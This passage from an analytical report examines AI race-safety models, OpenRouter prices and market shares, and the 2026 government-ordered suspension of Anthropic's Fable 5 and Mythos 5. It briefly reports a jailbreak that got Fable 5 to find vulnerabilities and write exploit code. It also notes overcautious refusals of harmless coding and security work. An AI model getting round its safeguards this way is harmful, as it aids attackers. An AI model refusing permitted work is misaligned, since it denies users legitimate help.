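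*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) explains part of this by adding luck. In its model of two states, a higher score makes winning more likely but not certain, and the size of the advantage depends on the race's decisiveness, m. A score lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 5 and 88 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety again approaches the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. Less decisive races are usually safer because cutting corners achieves less when luck matters more. Public information is also safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive, which in the main example means m above about 6.

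The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, while the Soviet Union had four. Open weights make it less likely that others will misjudge Chinese labs in this way, since anyone can test Kimi K3. Chinese labs can't test the models that OpenAI and Anthropic run only internally, so they may not know how far behind they are.

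### Spending a lead on safety

Under the formula Δ/e, a race becomes safer if the lead grows or enmity falls. Dario Amodei argued for a larger lead in an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, after DeepSeek released R1. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he said, both will keep pushing ahead. But if the United States is two years ahead, it could spend six months of that lead making its systems safe and still be in front. He prefers to get this lead through export controls on chips rather than faster American development, which would use up the time he wants for caution. He admitted the plan "may be futile".

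In Armstrong's model, the leader can give up more of its lead for safety than Amodei suggests. With a lead of 0.4 and e = 0.5, the leader gives up 0.8 in speed, twice its lead, and still wins because the follower also fears disaster and keeps some precautions. Amodei would spend only a quarter of the lead, but he was describing a lead of two years. The best open-weight models have recently trailed by only about four months on average.

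The lead also has to be over every rival, including American ones. Amodei answers that one law can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whereas no authority has comparable power over the United States and China. He agreed with opponents of AI legislation that if the United States slowed itself down, China would overtake it. He therefore argues that export controls would let the United States adopt domestic rules without being overtaken. Without such rules, American labs could use up the lead competing with each other.

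*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the follower is six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months, which supports Amodei's case for chip controls. However, Gan also finds that limiting the risk that the leader's labs may take each month can increase the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing, because the follower may catch up when both have very capable systems.

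*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Pausing slows a state down but is assumed to make its system completely safe. When one state has a clear lead (an advantage of 0.3) and there is little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the leader does best to pause, even if its rival races. In that case the leader still wins about 82 percent of the time, and the overall chance of catastrophe is under 3 percent, compared with 15 percent if both race.

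A real leader might not turn its spare lead into safety. The winner in Armstrong's model does so because it gains nothing from being further ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits keep growing with their capabilities. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. If the danger is small compared with the profits, both firms race whatever the gap between them. If the danger is greater, the leader may slow down, but usually only if it expects its rival to slow down too after catching up. In one example, the leader keeps racing because slowing down while its rival races would cost it 1.5 percent of its expected profits.

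A wider lead can also make a race more dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile will not use a risky technology until it has caught up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and others that a wider gap increases the risk when enmity is high. Export controls might increase both the lead and enmity. If they widened the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.9, the leader's safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.33.

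### Lowering enmity by agreement

Halving enmity (e) has the same effect as doubling the lead. With a lead of 0.2, cutting e from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and reduces the risk from 60 to 20 percent. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects to reduce it. Enmity can fall even if governments still dislike each other, because e also measures how much the loser suffers from coming second. A deal that guaranteed both countries some of the benefits would therefore lower e. Open weights might help too, because a country that loses the race can still use the winner's published model. Anthropic's plan for a long American lead and limited Chinese access would make losing worse for China.

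Roussel and colleagues find that states may agree to pause out of self-interest. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, again with σ = 0.1, a mutual pause is stable in their model if a disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state would pause regardless of what its rival did only if this ratio were above 8.9. Between those values, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the winner's advantage shrinks from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

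What each developer expects its rivals to do depends on what it can see of them. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) shows that firms with this shared preference may still race until disaster strikes if they learn of each other's decisions too slowly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that secret internal models make restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

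Gan shows why an agreement may also weaken with time. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a country that secretly resumed work would progress faster the later it did so. A follower could catch the leader in 12 months at the start of the pause, but in 5.7 months after two years. In his main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. These figures come from an invented scenario, but the problem would affect any pause that allows companies to keep buying chips.

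*The IAEA Solution* models another kind of agreement, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and stays out of the race, and the leader shares some discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep the agreement without an outside enforcer, but if the rewards of leading are high, this works only for certain sizes of the gap between them.

Amodei told ChinaTalk that treaties were worth having because they might make things 10 percent safer, but he thought only compelling evidence of danger would persuade two superpowers to hold back. Anthropic also argues that talks with China on safety go best when the United States has a large lead. Supporters of an agreement share much of this reasoning about races, but are more hopeful that governments can reduce enmity before one side is far ahead.

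### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption of a single winner suits a sudden breakthrough better than today's market. Anthropic says that calling the competition a race wrongly implies a finish line. Second place can be profitable for years, which gives developers less reason to take large risks to be first. But a developer in second place can also cause harm, and in Armstrong's model its precautions have no effect on the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues let both states' precautions affect the outcome and find that the danger rises, partly because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This assumption fits Moonshot better, since people use its models whether or not it is ahead.

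Safety work may also slow developers less than the models assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states that AI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. Some precautions, such as waiting for months of tests, surely do slow development, but a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Gan assumes that half of ordinary progress in safety needs no computing power of its own.

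Buyers can further reduce the disadvantage that safety brings in the race. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that developers have a profit motive for safety if the market or the threat of regulation demands it. There is some sign of such demand. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that many users keep paying several times the price of open models, and that downloadable models poorly serve customers who need an accountable supplier. Suppose that customers' preferences cancel half of safety's disadvantage. The follower must then give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose safety of 0.8 instead of 0.4.

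Competition for customers only encourages precautions that those customers value. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data, but it has little reason to pay for one that refuses to help somebody else build a weapon. Some safeguards drive customers away, as happened when American tools refused requests after the Hugging Face break-in.

Armstrong's model also doesn't let teams learn from each other's safety research. Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods. If sharing is added to the model, it lowers the risk only when the free precautions are better than what the follower would have taken anyway. Suppose both teams receive free precautions worth 0.1, with e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2. Each can drop 0.1 of its own precautions and go faster, so the leader's total safety is still 0.4 and the risk stays at 60 percent. Fudenberg and Koh's results are more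 encouraging, because faster safety research makes the firms in their model more willing to slow down, although it never rules out a race entirely.

Race models assume that a follower can overtake the leader, and this is the assumption that matters most for Chinese labs. A lab that relies entirely on distilling Claude can approach Claude but not pass it, so Anthropic would not have to cut precautions to stay ahead of it. If Anthropic slowed down, the copier would slow down too. But Chinese labs also do their own research, so a leader cannot rule out being overtaken. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that copying and theft reduce the benefit of racing, since the winner may not keep its advantage. However, a developer that expects cheap copies within months may hurry to earn its money back.

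Race models also leave out what happens when the follower publishes its weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyses the decision to publish separately, based on how long different people would otherwise need to obtain the model. Publication reduces that time to zero for both attackers and defenders. But the paper assumes that these actors do not compete for scarce inputs or learn from each other, so it cannot show whether a release makes rival developers hurry.

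### The missing measurements

In Armstrong's model, the risk when the leader is four months ahead depends on enmity, e, and on how long full safety would delay the leader. With e = 0.5, the leader can take every precaution if the delay is eight months or less. The risk is 20 percent if the delay is ten months and 60 percent if it is 20 months. Outsiders do not know how long the delay would be, and the labs may not know either. Enmity is even harder to measure, because a government has reasons to exaggerate how much it fears losing.

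Gan also calculated his 81 percent rather than measuring it. He assumed a six-month gap and a 12-month catch-up time, then worked out how much copying would produce them. Finding the real share would require training records from companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, or a period in which they lost access to American models but kept their chips. To judge open releases, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recommends collecting records of how quickly defenders fix problems, how often closed services refuse legitimate security work and what it costs to remove a model's safeguards.

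The central prediction of these race models is that developers will take fewer precautions when a rival gets close, and more when they pull ahead or come to trust that the rival will slow down. Developers' conduct since DeepSeek released R1 provides some evidence, but a company that weakens its safety rules after a Chinese release may also be responding to another American lab, to investors or to the US government.

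## What prices and usage data show

If Chinese open models limit what American companies can charge, closed developers should be cutting their prices or losing business. Economists have started looking for these effects in records from the marketplace OpenRouter. Customers who switch to open models clearly save money on each token, but there is much less evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic charges less because of these models.

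### How much cheaper open models are

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that open models cost 87 percent less than closed models with the same score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines eight tests of skills such as reasoning, mathematics and coding. If a closed model cost $3 per million input tokens, an open model with the same score would cost about 40 cents. The estimate is based on 152 models and accounts for each model's age and developer. The paper's price data cover several hundred models on OpenRouter and were collected between July 2023 and December 2025.

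The estimate covers open models from every country, including Meta's and Mistral's, so it is not specific to Chinese models. Three of the four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to both open and closed models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis kept a figure of about 90 percent in the 2026 journal version.

Competition between hosting companies, which do not have to pay to train the models, probably explains much of the gap. The number of hosts on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, when 14 open models each had at least ten hosts. Most closed models have a single seller, usually the developer. When other companies sell a closed model, they nearly always charge the developer's price.

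Prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025), a study for the OECD, found a fall of only 80 percent in two years, but it used a quality-adjusted price index rather than following the cheapest model at one fixed level of ability. The study also found that cheaper or better models replaced about 30 percent of the best-value models every month. The leading positions rotated among five or six developers, including DeepSeek.

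However, customers did not pay less per token on average. During 2025, the average price on OpenRouter stayed near $1 per million input tokens and between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens. As prices fell, customers moved to better models.

### What a finished task costs

A price per token can mislead, because one model may need far more tokens than another for the same job. According to Tunguz, OpenAI's prices from 30 July 2026 were $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, and $0.20 and $1.20 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. DeepSeek had launched V4 Flash in April at $0.14 and $0.28. Suppose a coding agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000:

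| Model | Input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 cents | 30 cents | 80 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.0 cents | 1.2 cents | 3.2 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.4 cents | 0.3 cents | 1.7 cents |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, using twice as many tokens | 2.8 cents | 0.6 cents | 3.4 cents |

DeepSeek's output price is less than a quarter of Luna's, but its price advantage on this job disappears if V4 Flash uses twice as many tokens as Luna. V4 Flash would have to use about 48 times as many tokens as Sol to cost as much. Kimi K3 costs a third as much per token as Claude Fable 5, so a customer saves nothing if K3 uses three times as many tokens. Bills also depend on discounts for text that a model has already processed, which matter a great deal for coding agents because they send the same files repeatedly.

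Correcting a cheaper model's mistakes can cost more than the model saves on tokens. Choosing V4 Flash over Sol saves 78 cents on the job above, but one extra minute spent correcting the result costs $1 if the programmer earns $60 an hour. Cheap models are therefore most attractive for large amounts of simple work that nobody checks line by line. Demirer and colleagues found this pattern on OpenRouter in late 2025. Translation customers used models with an average score of 0.32 on the index and paid 17 cents per million input tokens, while programmers used models that averaged 0.51.

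### Why customers keep paying for closed models

Many customers seem to pay more than they need to. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) use OpenRouter data to estimate that closed models accounted for 80 percent of use and 95 percent of revenue. Customers favored closed models even though they cost six times as much as open models on average, and open models usually matched the best closed models on benchmarks within three to six months.

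Nagle and Yue looked for cases in which customers used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. They calculated that if all these customers had switched, average prices would have fallen by more than 70 percent. Customers would have saved between $104 million and $146 million on OpenRouter in 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of the revenue that passed through the platform.

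Nagle and Yue's estimate for the whole market is $24.8 billion a year, or between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion depending on the market size they assume. This is a large extrapolation from a platform that handles just under 1 percent of the market. The estimate also accounts only for benchmark scores and price, though Nagle and Yue acknowledge that customers may be paying for trust or convenience, or to avoid foreign models. Some of these reasons are good. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, has reported security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The $24.8 billion therefore includes both money that customers waste and money they spend on qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

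Habit and experience also affect which models companies use. Demirer and colleagues studied companies that bought AI through Microsoft's Azure cloud between July 2023 and June 2025. In a typical month, more than half used only one model. Most of those that used several still sent more than 90 percent of their tokens to one.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a theoretical model to explain why openness can make it both easier and harder for customers to switch developers. An established developer sets its fee and decides how open to make its AI model. A company builds a product on that model, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness makes the first model cheaper for the company to adapt, but the company can reuse some of the published tools if it moves to the rival. Its staff also learn how the first model behaves and where it fails, and much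 of that knowledge is useless with another model.

The developer's best strategy depends on how much this experience matters. If it matters little, the developer is fully open, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. If it matters more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder. If it matters a great deal, the developer charges a low fee so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it, which allows the developer to be more open again. In this last case, a law requiring full openness could backfire, because the developer could no longer keep the customer and would have no reason to offer the low fee.

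By this logic, a start-up that chooses Kimi because it is cheap may later find it hard to switch to another model. But it can keep using Kimi without relying on Moonshot by moving to another host. Xu and colleagues also find that the harm from a law requiring openness can disappear if experience carries over from one model to another.

Customers who do switch models mostly stay within the same group, open or closed. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, used weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026 to estimate how use of one model responds to the prices of others. When the price of one open product rose by 10 percent, use of another open product rose by about 1.3 percent on average, while use of a closed product rose by less than 0.1 percent. When the price of a closed product rose, use likewise increased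 more for other closed products than for open ones. Overall, the effect was about 15 times stronger within each group than between them.

If closed developers were already charging as much as open rivals allowed, a small price rise should have driven many customers to open models. Lisk's result suggests that open models were not limiting closed prices this tightly, even on a platform where switching is easy. However, the prices of individual models hardly changed during his study, so he had to group the models into 20 broader products, whose average prices also changed when customers switched models. He also had to assume a size for the market outside OpenRouter, though the 15-fold difference held under other assumptions. His data end five months before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.

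### Chinese models' share of OpenRouter

Published figures for the Chinese share of OpenRouter differ so widely that they cannot all measure the same thing. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues had access to OpenRouter's own records of more than 100 trillion tokens for *State of AI* (2025). They work for OpenRouter and for a16z, which argues for American open models. Most later figures come from OpenRouter's public rankings or from analyses of them, including *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter* (Gülen, 2026), *One year of OpenRouter* (CodeSOTA, 2026) and *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026). The last three rows of the table are sums of figures from OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) on two dates.

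| Period | Chinese share | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to November 2025 | 13% on average, nearly 30% in the highest weeks | All tokens; Chinese open models | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| February 2026 | 61% | "Market share" | Gülen |
| April 2026 | 52% | Tokens of the top nine, from data by vendor | CodeSOTA |
| July 2026 | Over 50% | "Usage"; Chinese open models | Asplund |
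| Mid-September 2026 | 72% | Tokens of the top ten models | OpenRouter |
| Late October 2026 | 81% | Tokens of the top ten models | OpenRouter |
| Week of 19 October 2026 | At least 46% | All text requests | OpenRouter |

Part of the increase is real. The two top-ten figures use the same method, and the Chinese share rose nine points in the roughly six weeks between them. CodeSOTA also found that Chinese labs' tokens grew 39-fold in a year while the total grew 11-fold.

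Much of the remaining difference comes from the total used to calculate each share. According to Asplund, Chinese open models have grown from "a small fraction" only since March, which is consistent with 61 percent in February only if the two figures use different totals. A count of the ten most-used models leaves out hundreds of smaller ones and can miss large developers altogether. Alibaba's Qwen models received 4.7 percent of requests in October, though none was in the top ten. The developer of a popular model is also not always known. One of the ten most-used models of the past month was "Space Bunny Alpha", an unreleased model offered under a false name. The Chinese share of that month's top ten was 82 percent if a Chinese developer made it and 72 percent if not.

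Chinese developers' share of OpenRouter also depends on whether it is measured in tokens or requests. A coding agent that reads a whole program may use thousands of times as many tokens in one request as a customer who asks a short question. In late October, Chinese developers had between 46 and 54 percent of requests, depending on how many of the small developers in the "other" category were Chinese. About half is a more defensible figure for their share of the platform than 81 percent. Some writers also confuse Chinese models with open ones, but the 69.1 percent that Tunguz reports is for open models from any country.

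Token and request counts don't measure revenue. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had only about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of all spending, so its customers paid about seven times as much per token as other developers' customers. The rankings also include free use. In late October, two free models, from MiniMax and Nvidia, supplied about 15 percent of the top ten's tokens. Asplund says OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60 percent as cheap models spread.

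OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are young companies that build apps, and programming accounted for nearly half of their tokens in late 2025. More than half of the platform's use comes from outside the United States. YipitData (2026), a market data company, describes these customers as likely to be price-sensitive and quick to try cheaper models. The data leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, as well as anyone who uses ChatGPT. But they also leave out everyone who runs Qwen or DeepSeek on their own computers, so they miss some use of open models too.

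### Downloads, cloud use and revenue

Chinese models also lead in downloads, though by less than one might expect from the OpenRouter rankings. BestHub's *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (2026) puts Chinese models at 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones at 15.8 percent. By September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, and by January 2026 it had passed a billion downloads. Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, since a student who tries a model once and a bank that installs it to serve a million customers each count as one download.

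The number of models derived from Qwen is better evidence that people build on it. Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 in August 2026. BestHub reported more than 200,000 several months earlier, so the two counts must differ in what they include. Many derived models are small experiments that nobody uses commercially.

Cloud records suggest the opposite. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on Azure up to June 2025, although Microsoft also offered models from DeepSeek and Meta. But Azure was hardly a neutral marketplace, since Microsoft had a special relationship with OpenAI and did not yet sell Anthropic's models. The data also end before most of the growth in the use of Chinese models on OpenRouter.

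OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue kept growing through 2025 and 2026. Use of Chinese models could rise sharply at the same time because the whole market grew. Lisk's data show that weekly use of OpenRouter's leading models tripled in six months. A business might keep Claude for programming and start using DeepSeek to sort customer emails, a task it had never used AI for. Demirer and colleagues found a similar pattern when new American models came out. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 quickly became popular on OpenRouter, but use of the other leading models hardly changed. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly took customers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

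OpenAI's and Anthropic's growing revenue shows that customers have not left the leading closed developers in large numbers, though both companies might have earned even more without Chinese competition. So far, Chinese developers have taken a larger share of low-priced work than of revenue.

### Price cuts and free releases after R1

DeepSeek offered R1 at about a tenth of the price of leading models, according to André and colleagues. Closed developers mostly did not cut their prices in the following months, which suggests that they did not respond directly. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models keep their launch price for as long as they are on sale. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet five weeks after R1 and later sold Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly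 the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Several price cuts have explanations other than Chinese competition. OpenAI halved the input price of GPT-4o in August 2024, five months before R1. Google released the cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash two weeks after R1, but it had offered an experimental version in December 2024. According to YipitData, Anthropic cut its price by 67 percent with Opus 4.5 in late 2025. By then open models were stronger, but Google and xAI had also taken customers from Anthropic on OpenRouter.

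The best evidence that Chinese competition affects prices is more recent. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, three days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. Luna competes for work that cheap Chinese models do well. By mid-September it was the most used model on OpenRouter, just ahead of Tencent's Hy4 preview. After the cut, Sol cost 25 times as much per token as Luna. That gap is roughly what one would expect if open models limit prices only for work they can do. But the timing may be a coincidence, and OpenAI may have found a cheaper way to run Luna.

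OpenAI's decision to publish open weights is easier to connect to China. It released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, six and a half months after R1, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows modification and commercial use. Meta had been publishing Llama for years without OpenAI releasing an open language model in response, so DeepSeek's success is a more likely reason than open competition in general. Altman's admission that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history supports this. The release gave customers an American alternative, but OpenAI's open models had handled only 1.65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter by the end of November 2025, compared with 14.37 trillion for DeepSeek's models, although DeepSeek's total covers a full year.

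Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and competition among American companies would have lowered prices even without China. The typical price of a model on OpenRouter fell sharply between mid-2023 and early 2024, well before R1 was released. American competition can also take customers from open models. Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Demirer and colleagues attribute the fall to closed xAI models such as Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in one popular coding app.

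These causes are hard to separate because better algorithms are partly a result of Chinese competition. When DeepSeek or Moonshot publishes a model that needs less computing power, American developers can study the design and lower their own costs. Such savings come from technology but are partly due to China, and Google and Nvidia also contributed to the fall in prices. Separating the causes would require knowing OpenAI's and Anthropic's costs for each model. If costs and prices both fell by 80 percent, technology could explain the cut, but if prices fell further than costs, competition must have reduced the profit margin.

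Customers can also switch models for reasons unrelated to price. For example, use of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 surged in June 2026 after Anthropic switched off two models. The evidence so far suggests that Chinese competition did much to bring about cheap models and gpt-oss, but had little effect on the price of the best closed models.

### Below-cost prices and the incentive to invest

Low prices may not last if Chinese developers are selling at a loss. They could use money from investors or the state to win customers, wait for competitors to give up and then charge more. In trade disputes, people often call this dumping.

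Independent hosts can run Chinese models that have open weights, and their prices offer a partial test of whether the developers sell below cost. Hosts such as Fireworks and Together have no reason to lose money for Beijing's benefit, so if they can sell a model at about the same price as its developer, that price probably covers the cost of running it. The test is imperfect because the hosts' investors may also accept losses for a time. American companies subsidise prices too, as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1. Tunguz describes AI companies in general as moving from "share-taking subsidies" to profitable prices.

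Raising prices later would also be difficult with an open model. If Moonshot drove out its competitors and then tripled the price of Kimi K3, any company with enough chips could undercut it using the same weights. But Moonshot could keep its next model closed, as Alibaba has so far done with the preview of Qwen4-Max. Customers who had built products around Kimi would then have to pay more, keep using an ageing model or bear the cost of switching. Xu and colleagues' model includes this lock-in as a motive for a low introductory fee, which can be profitable even if no competitor leaves the market.

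The investment objection is harder to answer, because a host's price can cover the cost of running a model without covering the cost of training it. Suppose a developer spends $500 million on training and can then process a million tokens for $1. If it charges $2 per million, it recovers its investment after 500 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights and competing hosts bring the price down to $1.10, it needs 5,000 trillion. OpenRouter handled a little over 100 trillion in 2025. A closed developer faces the same problem if customers consider its model no better than the open one.

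Higher sales may not make up for lower prices, at least at first. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when one host of an open model cuts its price by 10 percent, use of the model on that host grows by about 12 percent, so the host's revenue rises by only about 1 percent. Some of that growth comes from customers switching from other hosts of the same model. A price cut across the whole market would therefore increase use by less and reduce total revenue. The estimate covers day-to-day changes, so it doesn't include the many new uses companies may find for cheaper AI over several years.

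The largest American companies' spending plans for 2026 show little sign of reduced investment, and DeepSeek could still raise billions while giving its models away. Competition may have a greater effect on companies that want to enter the market. The number of closed developers on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025, while the number of open developers grew to 75. Demirer and colleagues take this to suggest that new closed developers have less to gain. Founders may also have decided that the leaders were too far ahead, regardless of Chinese competition.

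Fortune's article argues that closed models without a clear lead in ability are losing customers to cheap open models and to the best closed ones. If that is right, Chinese competition could make the top of the market more concentrated. A new American developer often has to sell a good model before it can afford to train an excellent one. If Qwen and DeepSeek win those customers, fewer companies may grow large enough to challenge OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

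## What happened when access to models was cut off

Customers can ignore a price change, but if a supplier withdraws a model, they have to use another one, wait or do without. Withdrawals therefore test dependence on a supplier better than price changes do. A withdrawal can also serve as a natural experiment, a change that affects some people and not others and that researchers did not arrange. The clearest case came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models worldwide. Beijing is not known to have stopped a major open release, so the evidence about dependence on China comes mostly from who builds on Chinese weights and from the limits Chinese officials have proposed.

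### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), at 5:21 pm Eastern time that Friday Anthropic received a US Commerce Department directive barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model. The ban covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

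According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The rules covered more than foreign customers. An American company could break them if its software passed a foreign employee's request to Fable 5, even if the employee never opened an Anthropic product.

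The government said little about its reasons. The administration said publicly that hostile actors might get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, but officials told the company they had learned of a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

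Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, attackers could already get everything the order denied them from a Chinese model. But almost everything known about the jailbreak that triggered the order comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to make it look minor.

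Some observers suspected a political motive, though customers lost access whatever the reason. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote on X that he could not tell whether the directive was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the directive on itself by describing its product as a munition.

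Access returned in stages. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after about eighteen days. Anthropic's international security partners were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the company announced the end of the controls.

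Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also stops more harmless coding requests than before, and these go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly and set aside computing power for official tests. It presents these as its own commitments, not as formal terms for lifting the controls, though it had an obvious reason to make them. Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use Fable 5 before paying extra, which looks like a separate, ordinary commercial decision.

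The suspension was a fairly mild test of dependence, because few businesses could have rebuilt their systems around Fable 5 in three days, and those still using Opus 4.8 could carry on. Companies whose software switches automatically to the newest model were most at risk. Losing Opus 4.8 as well would have been a far more revealing test, and more damaging.

OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.6, was not a reliable backup either, because the US government also asked the company to limit it to a preview for selected partners, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*.

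### Whether users moved to GLM-5.2

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the directive, and published the weights the next day. It cost about a tenth as much as Fable 5. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post based on OpenRouter data, gives these shares of the tokens that customers sent to models:

| Developer | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
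| Z.ai | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |

The post concludes that most of the share Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, but its own figures do not support this very well. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by about 0.3 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the week of the launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, while Z.ai's grew by about 1.9 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost went to GLM-5.2, that would explain only a sixth of Z.ai's growth.

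The comparison supports the post's conclusion better if we assume that Anthropic would have kept its 20.7 percent of a growing market. It would then have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens in the last week, about 1 trillion more than it did. That shortfall equals roughly half of Z.ai's growth. But DeepSeek and Google also lost share in June, although nobody had switched off their models, so GLM-5.2 may simply have taken work from other cheap models.

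The zero for Z.ai is also misleading. The post's daily figures show that the older GLM-5.1 was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, so the table seems to count only GLM-5.2. Counting both models, Z.ai's share rose from 1–2 percent to about 7 percent.

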